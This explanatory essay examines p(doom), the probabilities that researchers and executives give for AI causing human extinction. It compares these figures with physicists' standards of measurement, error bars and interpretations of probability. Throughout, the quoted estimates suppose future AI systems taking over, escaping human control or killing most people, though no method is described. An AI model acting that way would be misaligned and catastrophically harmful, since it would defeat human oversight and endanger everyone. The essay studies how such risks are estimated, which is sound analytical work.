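# Subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe and the standards of physical measurement

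## The numbers people give for AI doom, and what "probability" can mean

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term developed on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and spread through the AI industry in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Researchers, executives and critics have since published figures from below 0.01% to above 99.99%. People disagree about these figures partly because of their views on AI and partly because of their views on what a probability is. None of the figures comes from a measurement, and many people trained in the physical sciences distrust them because they have no data, tested model or error bar behind them. Others regard them as a normal way to say how strongly one believes something.

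The question reached a wider public in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, announced his resignation on X, writing that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried both posts the next day, and by 10 September Coxon's had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). In Britain, the radio station Gaydio reported that the politician Darren Jones had cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

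Hubinger's claim was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. He called the risk from existing models "low", as GDN Online reported, and worried about later systems that might develop and improve themselves, though he did not explain how they would kill people. His decade runs to September 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, attacked the figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half and may confuse Hubinger's deadline with Coxon's. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* attached the 10% to the word "could", which makes it a claim about what the technology will be capable of. A p(doom) is the chance that AI *will* kill everyone, and that is the natural reading of a number with a deadline.

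### Figures from near zero to near certainty

Most of the quotations in circulation appear in two collections, ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website If Anyone Builds It. ControlAI is a campaign group, and the website is for a book that argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone, so both publishers have reason to favour alarming statements. The press also reports low figures, as in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, and some that executives gave in public, as in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The people who volunteer a number are not a random sample of the field either. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Shendruk describes, no group's median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was above 4.75%.

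| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | below 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | none given | TechRadar |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | "killer robots annihilating humanity" (a senator's question) | "5 to 10 years" | ControlAI |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind, 2023 | "like 20 percent or something" | her own death from AI | 2100 | If Anyone Builds It |
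| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher, 2023 | 20% | "most humans die" | 10 years after powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Christiano, same statement | 46% | humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" | 10 years after powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, 2024 | 50% | AI systems "wiping us all out" | "an undefined time period" | If Anyone Builds It |
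| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety, 2023 | above 80%, up from about 20% two years before | "doom", not spelled out | none given | If Anyone Builds It |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.999999% | humanity wiped out | none given | TechRadar |

The exact values of the most extreme estimates deserve some suspicion. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, which implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival, while TechRadar's version implies 1 in 100 million. Few readers will notice that these chances differ by a factor of 10,000. LeCun has more recently avoided giving a figure. He wrote that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", an event that itself has no agreed probability.

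### Different questions behind the same word

Very few of these people are answering the same question, partly because they have different events in mind. Christiano gave two figures on the same day, and the larger is more than double the smaller because he thinks people could lose control of their future and mostly survive. A journalist could report either as his p(doom). Amodei doesn't say what counts as going "really, really badly". ControlAI records him as giving, in October 2023, a 10% to 25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Yampolskiy's near-certainty is easier to understand given what he counts. Business Insider lists three outcomes that he predicts: everyone dies, everyone suffers and wishes for death, or people lose their purpose because AI does every job and all creative work better. People would not ordinarily call the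 last of these extinction.

The estimate given by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has been reported in at least four versions. In an interview that Fortune reported, he put a "sort of 10% to 20% chance" on AI systems taking over, and called it a "wild guess". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports his estimate as 10% to 20% for human extinction within three decades. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports 10% to 20% for extinction, with no deadline. Some of the variation may come from Hinton himself, since he has answered the question many times. In June 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but didn't give that number because other people thought the risk was lower. So he has two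 estimates for the same event, one from his own reading of the arguments and a lower one that defers to his colleagues.

The probability of extinction depends on the deadline as well as the event. Suppose that the chance of extinction were the same every year and came to 10% over a decade. The chance of surviving a decade would be 0.9, so the chance of surviving the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would be 0.9 raised to the power 7.4, or about 0.46. Someone who believed this would answer "10%" if asked about the next decade and "54%" if asked about the period to 2100. Nobody in the debate thinks the yearly risk is constant (Hubinger worries that it will rise), so this calculation can't be used to convert his figure, but it illustrates how unclear an estimate can be when it doesn't include a date.

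The condition is the part that speakers most often leave out. Some estimates assume that a certain kind of AI exists, and others include the possibility that nobody builds it in time. Write S for "someone builds superintelligence by the deadline". The rules of probability connect the two sorts of estimate:

P(doom) = P(doom given S) × P(S) + P(doom without S) × P(no S)

Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, that it carries a 20% risk of doom if it does, and that the risk from AI is otherwise negligible. Then P(doom) = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0 × 0.50 = 0.10. This person can honestly say "20%", meaning the risk if superintelligence arrives, or "10%", meaning the overall risk. If the risk without superintelligence were 2%, the overall risk would be 11%.

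Using the same formula, two people can agree about how dangerous the technology is and still publish very different figures because they disagree about how soon it will be built. If both accept the 20%, but one gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving by the deadline and the other gives it a 10% chance, their totals are 18% and 2%.

Some of the strongest statements are conditional and include no number. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sums up his view as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies". By itself, this gives no probability that anyone will build it. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expected people to lose control permanently of any superintelligence built "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. Because his statement depends on the state of safety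 research, it does not yield a p(doom) without an estimate of how likely that research is to succeed in time.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on whether governments and companies will respond, and If Anyone Builds It criticises single figures for this reason. One person may say 80% because the catastrophe seems impossible to prevent, and another may say 80% because it seems preventable but nobody seems willing to act. The practical advice that follows from these two views is nearly opposite. The site favours giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. This seems right to the extent that a reader wants to know what to do, but a reader who only wants to know what will happen still needs the responses averaged into one figure.

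### What a probability can refer to

Even with the event, deadline and condition all settled, "10%" could mean three things.

A probability may be a relative frequency, which is the share of similar trials in which an event occurs. If 3 flights in every 10 million crashed, the relative frequency of crashes would be 0.0000003, and anyone with the records could check the count. Shendruk mentions the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on a century of aviation data, and contrasts them with the odds of extinction by AI, which has never happened.

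A probability may be a physical chance, a tendency that belongs to the thing itself. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so each nucleus has a 50% chance of decaying within that time. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, this is a fact about the single nucleus. It would hold even if no other caesium existed, and knowing more about the nucleus would not improve the prediction.

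Or it may be a credence, also called a subjective probability, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who has never looked up the thousandth decimal digit of pi may reasonably give a credence of 0.1 to its being a 7. The 0.1 describes what the person knows. It doesn't describe a chance or a series of trials, because arithmetic fixes the digit and there is only one such digit. If they look it up, they will find a 9, and their credence will drop to zero although nothing about pi has changed.

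In practice these meanings overlap. A physicist who knows the half-life of caesium will adopt a credence of 50% that a given nucleus decays within 30 years, and a weather forecaster's "70% chance of rain" is a credence supported by physics, long records and a history of checked forecasts. P(doom) figures are credences too. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", and Hinton told CNN in August 2026, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". Nobody offered these figures as frequencies, so it would be a mistake to fault them for not being frequencies. The sides disagree about whether a credence with so little support is worth stating.

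### Terms from measurement and inference

An error bar is a range around a measured value that expresses its uncertainty at a given level of confidence. A student who times a pendulum to find the acceleration of gravity might report 9.81 ± 0.02 metres per second squared at 68% confidence. This means that ranges produced this way should contain the true value about 68 times in 100, if the student has allowed for every source of error. In 2011, an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. The question had no time limit, so Legg chose one, within a year of something like human-level AI. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", a range with no confidence level and no measurement at its centre, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

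Statistical uncertainty comes from random scatter, and repeating the measurement reduces it. The student sometimes presses the stopwatch early and sometimes late, and averaging a hundred timings instead of twenty-five halves the resulting uncertainty. Systematic uncertainty comes from possible bias in the instrument or method, which repetition does not reduce. A stopwatch that runs 1% slow makes every swing look 1% too short and the acceleration about 2% too large, so the student would get roughly 10.0 however many swings went into the average. Likewise, asking more people for their opinions reduces the scatter in the average answer but not any error they all share.

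A prior is the credence a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, a prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false changes the odds to 3 to 9, which is a credence of 25%. Two people who agree on the ratio can still reach very different credences if their priors differ.

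A reference class is the set of past cases to which one compares an event to estimate its probability. Most events belong to many classes, and the estimate depends on which class one chooses. Shendruk compares AI doom with religious predictions of the end of the world, all of which have failed, so the frequency in that class is zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares it with human power over less intelligent species, most of which have fared badly. Neither comparison is absurd, and there is no universally accepted rule for choosing between them.

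### Four positions

There are four main positions on p(doom). Experimentalists think a number about the world should count as a result only if it comes with data, a tested model and an error bar. Frequentists take probabilities to be long-run relative frequencies, and falsificationists require that a scientific claim could turn out to conflict with observation. Both hold that an unrepeatable event such as extinction by AI has no testable probability. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, revised on evidence by Bayes' theorem, and hold that a person can properly put a number on a one-off event. Advocates of imprecise probability also accept degrees of belief, but think that when evidence is thin, a range or a set of probabilities represents them better than one number.

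## The experimentalist's case that a number needs data, a model and an error bar

Physicists expect anyone who reports a number about the world to explain how they obtained it. Philip Ball, a science writer with a PhD in physics and a former editor at *Nature* (Physics World, *Philip Ball*), held Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" to this standard within a week of the post. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball complained that no one seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at the figure. "It seems plucked out of thin air," he wrote, "which is not how probabilities work." He thought Hubinger was acting in good faith, and the number is not his main target. A month later, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued that the real dispute is about how the AI industry frames the debate, and "not about the numbers or probabilities".

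The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, gives a fuller version of the objection in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. titotal argues that every estimate of the risk of human extinction, from any cause, contains some invented numbers, though it may also rest on evidence. Researchers have often studied parts of a threat in great detail, but titotal thinks the detail rarely bears on the part that matters, and that the resulting figures are "more likely to confuse than to elucidate".

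Other people with a background in physics disagree with Ball and titotal, or object for different reasons. Michael Nielsen, a physicist by training who helped found quantum computing, believes that the danger is real, but in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) he calls the concept of a "probability of doom" "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. Sean Carroll, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said in late 2023 that he didn't think it useful to worry much about extinction by AI. His main reason, that language models do not think or hold values as people do, concerns AI rather than probability.

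Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a highly advanced AI. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he had made calculations similar to those physicists did before the first nuclear test, and that he put the chance of such an AI endangering humanity's existence at 90%. Tegmark and Ball agree that a probability should come from a calculation, but Tegmark thinks that someone can do the calculation.

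No published survey shows how common any of these views is among physicists. Some of the bluntest statements of the objection come from outside physics. Gold (2026), a software engineer, writes in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that these probabilities "don't come from actual data, a model, or observations". He contrasts them with forecasts during the COVID pandemic, when epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Shendruk, a journalist, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Anyone may hold the experimentalist's standard of evidence, and physicists need not apply it to these probabilities.

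### Past cases or a trusted theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster who has to convince a sceptic needs either past cases, which insurers use, or a theory that describes how the event would come about. They hold that personal judgement can't replace these, because it must itself rest on past cases or a theory, and that a forecaster with neither has only made up a number.

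They accept that past cases are a matter of degree. Coin tosses resemble earlier coin tosses very closely. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers go into the comparison, and that is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to match with earlier ones, and extinction by AI is harder still. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, with the industrial revolution and with accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty lies there. (Philosophers have a more general worry about choosing comparisons, the reference class problem, which applies even to car insurance.)

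With a good theory, a forecaster can calculate a probability without past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Holmes has worked out what the thief is doing, so he can calculate the odds of catching him at a given house even though nothing like it has happened before. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how governments will respond, and no one has a trusted theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. This assumption is shaky, and even if it were correct, it would have no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

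They make an exception for one threat to humanity, a large asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They can also estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe, and so calculate the probability of an impact that large.

Extending a curve beyond the data is not always so reliable. titotal did this for terrorism, using data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths per attack followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extended to the whole human population, the curve gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The trend held over a thousandfold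 range of death tolls, and the calculation extended it over a further ten-millionfold range. Across that further range, changing the exponent, which sets how steeply the curve falls, by 0.5 changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000. The exponent had varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period studied. Asteroid estimates are more reliable because astronomers can count large asteroids through telescopes without waiting for impacts.

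So a probability based on a great deal of data can still be worthless, and there is far less data on AI than on terrorism. titotal points out that an estimate based on a similar count of deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but the count would cover only existing systems, and people who worry about extinction are mostly worried about later ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against anyone who presents a p(doom) as a finding that a sceptic should accept, but it may not rule out every use of weak evidence. Weak evidence can make some answers more reasonable than others even when it can't identify the right one. In titotal's example, a person who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is below a few billion and probably above ten thousand. titotal replies that the probability of a disaster, unlike a population, has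 no natural limits. It could be one in ten or one in a trillion, so a guess can be wrong by much more.

### What physicists ask of a number

The student who timed a pendulum to find the acceleration of gravity can meet the usual requirements in an afternoon. After defining the quantity, the student needs a measurement model, which is an equation that connects the quantity to things that instruments can read. For a pendulum of length L that takes a time T to swing out and back, the model is:

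g = 4π²L / T²

A length of 1.000 metres and a time of 2.006 seconds give 9.81 metres per second squared.

Next comes the uncertainty budget, a list of everything that could have made the answer wrong, with a size for each item. Suppose the student finds T 25 times and the results scatter by 0.01 seconds. The uncertainty of the average is 0.01 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.002 seconds. Suppose also that the ruler could be out by up to 1 millimetre either way. If every error in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 1 divided by the square root of 3, or about 0.6 millimetres. The model then gives the effect of each item on the result:

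(uncertainty of g / g)² = (uncertainty of L / L)² + (2 × uncertainty of T / T)²

The ruler contributes about 0.006 to the uncertainty and the timing about 0.020, which combine to about 0.02. The student reports 9.81 ± 0.02, and anyone who doubts this can check each line.

A p(doom) usually lacks an agreed definition, because speakers have different events in mind. Even with one, no accepted equation calculates the chance of extinction in 2036 from things people can measure today, such as the test results of AI systems. Without such a model, there are no inputs to list in an uncertainty budget, and so no error bar. People have built models that divide the path to catastrophe into steps, but the values they enter for the steps are mostly judgements too.

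Particle physicists also set a threshold for claiming a discovery. In July 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced a new particle, which turned out to be the Higgs boson. Each team had counted collisions that looked like the decay of a Higgs boson and compared the count with what known processes alone would produce. Physicists customarily require an excess of five sigma, or five standard deviations above the expected background. If there were no new particle, chance would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million experiments.

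Particle physicists are this strict because smaller excesses have often disappeared. In December 2015 both teams reported signs of another particle, with about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. The signs fell well short of five sigma and were gone by the following summer, after the teams collected more data. By then, theorists had written hundreds of papers to explain them.

Five sigma describes how surprising the Higgs boson data would be if there were no particle, not a 99.99997% chance that the particle exists. To calculate the probability that it exists, a physicist would need a prior, and the teams that announced the discovery did not have to agree on one. P(doom) is that kind of probability, so demanding "five sigma" for it makes little sense. The demands for a defined event, a model and a list of uncertainties still apply.

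### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting the Earth

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid between about 40 and 90 metres across that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of the chance passed 1% in late January 2025 and reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever given for an object of that size or larger. By 24 February the estimate had fallen to 0.004%.

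Astronomers calculate such a probability from measurement errors. Each telescope image gives the asteroid's position in the sky, with a small uncertainty. Many slightly different orbits fit the images about equally well, and a computer uses the laws of gravity to calculate where a large sample of them lead. If 31 in every 1,000 of these orbits, weighted by how well they fit, hit the Earth in 2032, the probability is 3.1%.

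The rise and the collapse both follow from this method. The asteroid's possible positions in 2032 stretched along a narrow strip through space. Suppose the strip was 1.3 million kilometres long and every position on it was equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lay on the strip, it would cover 1% of the length. New observations might shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres with the Earth still on it, and the probability of impact would rise to 3%. More observations might shorten the strip again and leave the Earth outside, and the probability would fall to almost zero. Positions near the middle of the real strip were more likely, but the principle is the same. The collapse didn't show that 3% had been a mistake, because a 3% chance of impact implies a 97% chance that better measurements will eventually rule the impact out.

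An impact by 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032 would have been a single event, with no series of similar cases in which to count strikes. In February 2025 the asteroid was already on a path that would either meet the Earth or miss. The 3.1% described what astronomers did not yet know about that path, so it was a credence, like the 10% for an unknown digit of pi. This is a problem for one version of the experimentalist's case, because physicists accepted a probability for an unprecedented event. Gold objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and Shendruk objects that it has never happened before.

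The 3.1% also had no error bar, and nobody seems to have objected. The figure already took the uncertainty about the orbit into account. An experimentalist would therefore do better to ask which uncertainties went into a p(doom), and how it was calculated from them, than to ask for its error bar.

For the asteroid, this question had a good answer. Astronomers knew the size of their telescopes' errors from long experience with other objects, and they had tested the theory of gravity for centuries. The European Space Agency's own calculation peaked at 2.8%. They also knew which observations would change the number. But the physics covered only part of the problem, because NASA's figure was the chance of an impact if nobody intervened. As titotal notes, scientists can estimate the chance that a giant asteroid is heading for the Earth, but they have no reliable way to estimate the chance that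 people would manage to deflect it. With AI, almost the whole question concerns what people will do and build.

### Judgement inside the error bar

Physicists do allow personal judgement into their uncertainties. The standard authority is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which seven international scientific and standards bodies first issued in 1993. It sorts evaluations of uncertainty into two types. Type A uses statistics on repeated readings, as with the student's 25 timings. Type B uses anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or general experience with the instrument. The student's allowance for the ruler was Type B.

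The GUM bases a Type B uncertainty on a probability distribution "based on the degree of belief that an event will occur", which it notes is often called subjective probability. Laboratories combine Type A and Type B uncertainties in one formula and treat them alike. Type B isn't necessarily less reliable than Type A. According to the GUM, a standard deviation from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, and an experienced technician may estimate the uncertainty better than that. A laboratory that takes only one reading has no scatter to analyse, so its entire uncertainty is Type B.

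Subjective probability therefore has a place in physical measurement, but the role of a Type B judgement is limited. The GUM applies to "a well-defined physical quantity", and the judgement concerns one input to a model of that quantity. Most of the sources the GUM lists for these judgements are records of earlier measurements, such as certificates and specifications.

A bad judgement also does limited damage to a measurement. If the student's ruler was really out by up to 3 millimetres, the uncertainty should have been 0.026 instead of 0.020, but the answer would still be close to 9.81. In the earlier AI example, by contrast, a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 20% risk of doom if it arrives gave a total of 10%. If the 20% should have been 60%, the total should have been 30%. Both inputs are judgements, so no instrument reading constrains the total.

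### Error bars that were too small

Experimentalists' own error bars have a mixed record. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second. The modern value is 299,792, so he was wrong by about four times his stated uncertainty. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), Max Henrion and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of the speed of light and other constants with later, much better values. The later values fell outside the old error bars far more often than they should have. Henrion and Fischhoff connected this result with experiments in which people are too sure of their answers to factual questions. Physicists have to estimate how large their undiscovered errors might be, and they tend to estimate too low.

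The physicist David Bailey made a much larger comparison in *Not Normal* (2017). He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from particle physics, nuclear physics, medicine and other fields, and checked how often two measurements of the same quantity disagreed by more than their uncertainties allowed. If errors followed a normal distribution, a five-sigma disagreement would occur about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found them up to 100,000 times more often, or as often as about once in 17 comparisons.

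One of the best-known failures came in September 2011 from OPERA, an experiment in Italy that timed neutrinos (very light particles that pass easily through rock) from CERN, 730 kilometres away. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team put the statistical uncertainty at 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty at 7.4, which combine to about 10.1, so the effect was six sigma. The result had data, a model, an error bar and more significance than particle physicists require for a discovery. A few months later the team found that a loose fibre-optic cable had shifted the timing by about 70 nanoseconds, and that a clock was also faulty. After corrections, the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light to within the uncertainty.

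The uncertainty budget didn't include the loose cable, because nobody knew about it. Most physicists had doubted the result anyway. A century of evidence supported the theory that nothing travels faster than light, so an unknown mistake seemed more likely than relativity being wrong. They weighed the new data against what they already believed, and for some months they had only their judgement to estimate the size of the unknown mistake.

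### When there is no measurement at all

Physicists also use judgement and are often overconfident, but this only partly defends p(doom) against their criticism, because physicists can check their work and find their errors. Later, more accurate measurements of the speed of light showed that Birge's error bar was too small, and the OPERA team found the cable by checking its timing equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that forecasters must allow for the chance that their model is wrong, which the model itself can't be used to calculate. In physics, Bailey's thousands of repeated measurements provide a rough substitute for that calculation, since they show how often unknown problems occur and how large they tend to be. No similar record exists for predictions of human extinction, and since experts underestimate their errors even with good instruments, those making these predictions without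 any probably do too.

As a teenager, Nielsen found the claim that moving clocks run slow obviously wrong, but he came to accept it because there were many facts he could not explain without it. Physicists as a group also changed their minds, and quickly. By contrast, he sees few people change their minds about anything large in the debate about AI, and he blames the difficulty of the problem more than the people. He thinks the existing arguments for and against the danger are weak.

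If we treat people as instruments and their opinions as readings, an experimentalist would check whether the reading depends on how it is taken. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, did this in surveys of American college graduates that titotal describes. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, researchers showed graduates from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. A physicist who found such an effect in a thermometer would stop using it until someone had explained the effect. However, the graduates were not experts, and the surveys differed in both the question format and the examples, so the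 result can't be applied directly to someone like Hubinger.

The lack of a measurement counts against low figures as well as high ones. Physicists can set an upper limit on the probability of an event they have never seen, but only if they have been looking for it. If something has not happened in n similar trials, the upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so three hundred trials without an event give a limit of 1%. This is how physicists know that protons are extremely stable, since they have watched enormous tanks of water for decades without finding one that decayed. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there are no trials from which to calculate a limit, and the absence of deaths so far is not evidence of safety. Yann LeCun's "below 0.01%" therefore needs support just as much as Hubinger's "more than 10%".

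Ignorance does not justify a moderate figure either. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his attempt at a modest answer is too high by a factor of 700. A geologist could correct Ed, but nobody can yet do the same for estimates about AI, and 5% could be far too high or far too low.

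Physicists warn people about dangers that are not certain. An international network of observatories issues a formal notice when an asteroid more than 10 metres across has a chance of impact above 1%, and it issued one for 2024 YR4 in January 2025. The network could set that threshold in advance because different teams who analyse the same observations get nearly the same probability. If a government set a 1% threshold for p(doom), whether the threshold was met would depend on which researcher the government asked.

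## The case that one-off events have no testable probability

Some critics of p(doom) think that better evidence would not make it testable, because extinction by AI can happen only once. They give two different reasons, which people often confuse. Frequentists hold that a single event has no probability. Falsificationists object that "30%" is consistent with both extinction and survival.

A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the other. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous, came to believe that single events have probabilities. Vaden Masrani, who researches Bayesian methods in machine learning, rejects probabilities that people make up without data, but he writes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020) that he is not a frequentist. In the notes to their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, he and Ben Chugg also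 decline to defend frequentism.

### Probability as a property of a series

John Venn, the English logician known for his diagrams, gave an early and detailed account of probability as frequency in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He also saw its main difficulty. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. If John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, the two figures support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

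The mathematician Richard von Mises made the theory precise from 1919 onwards. He regarded probability as a science of observable things, like mechanics, and its subject as "mass phenomena and repetitive events", in the words of von Mises's *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. Games of chance were his standard example. He defined probability only within what he called a collective, an endless series of trials that meets two conditions. One is that the share of trials with a given outcome A settles towards a fixed value as the number of trials, n, grows:

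P(A) = limit of (number of trials with outcome A) / n

The other condition is that the series is random. If trials are selected by any rule that doesn't use their own outcomes, the share among them must settle towards the same value. Von Mises illustrated this with a road that has a large stone at every mile and a small one at every tenth of a mile between. The share of large stones settles towards one in ten, but a walker who has just passed a large stone knows that the next nine will be small, so the stones are not a collective. On a fair roulette wheel, no rule for choosing which spins to bet on changes the share of wins, which is why gambling systems fail.

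Von Mises's most famous example is a man's chance of dying. German insurers recorded 940 deaths within the year among 85,020 insured men aged 40, a frequency of about 0.011. Von Mises thought this number applied to the class of insured men but not to any individual in it. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us".

Someone might try to find the probability for one man, Mr X, by narrowing the class to men of his age who smoke, then to those who also have his job. Von Mises replied that if we keep narrowing, "we shall be left finally with this individual alone". The blog post *von Mises* (2014), which quotes the passage, objects that a description still defines a class when only one living person fits it, because other people could fit it too. On this view, the narrowing stops only because the data run out. This objection seems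 right, and it weakens the frequentist's case against p(doom). "A superintelligence built by companies in a race" describes a class that could have many members, although it has none yet. The frequentist can still object that nobody has data on that class, but this is a weaker objection than saying the probability is meaningless.

Physicists also assign probabilities to single events, such as the 3.1% chance they gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 of hitting the Earth. A frequentist can explain some of these cases. The 50% chance that a caesium-137 nucleus decays within 30 years comes from measurements on large numbers of nuclei, so perhaps it is a property of the group.

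In *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959), Popper argued against this move with the example of a very long series of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time. Two or three of the throws use a fair die instead. These few throws leave the long-run frequency at a quarter, yet the probability of a six on each of them is surely one sixth. Popper concluded that a probability belongs to the physical set-up that produces an outcome, so a single throw can have one.

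A reader made a similar point in the comments on *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom) from the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that works on philosophy and AI. Nobody has thrown a symmetrical die with 1,500 sides, but anyone can work out that each side has a 1 in 1,500 chance. The reply on the Cosmos Institute site was that a real die with so many sides would be almost a ball, so the result might depend on how it was made and rolled. The reader has the stronger argument. These doubts make the 1 in 1,500 less secure, but they give no reason to prefer another number because they don't favour any particular side.

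So frequentists are wrong to rule out all probabilities for single events, but the examples that refute them involve well-understood mechanisms. The die has a known shape, and the asteroid moves under well-tested laws. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, uses this to distinguish asteroid impacts from AI doom. People who disagree about the probability of an asteroid impact accept the same mechanism and differ only over its inputs, so new observations bring their estimates closer. People who disagree about AI doom have different accounts of what would cause it, and some deny that any of the proposed causes is real.

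One commenter answered that the world already contains a great deal of evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, which an ideal reasoner could use to settle the question regardless of their prior. This may be true, but the people who publish p(doom) figures are not ideal reasoners, and their estimates from the same evidence range from near zero to near certainty.

### A claim that no outcome can contradict

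In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that a theory is scientific because it forbids something. "All swans are white" forbids black swans, so one black swan refutes it. Probability claims were a problem for this view because they forbid nothing. If a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, a thousand heads in a row is still possible. He proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the theory forbade them.

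This rule works well for coins. In 1,000 tosses, a coin with a 30% chance of heads should give about 300 heads, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5. A result of 500 heads would be nearly 14 standard deviations too high, which is enough to reject the 30% figure.

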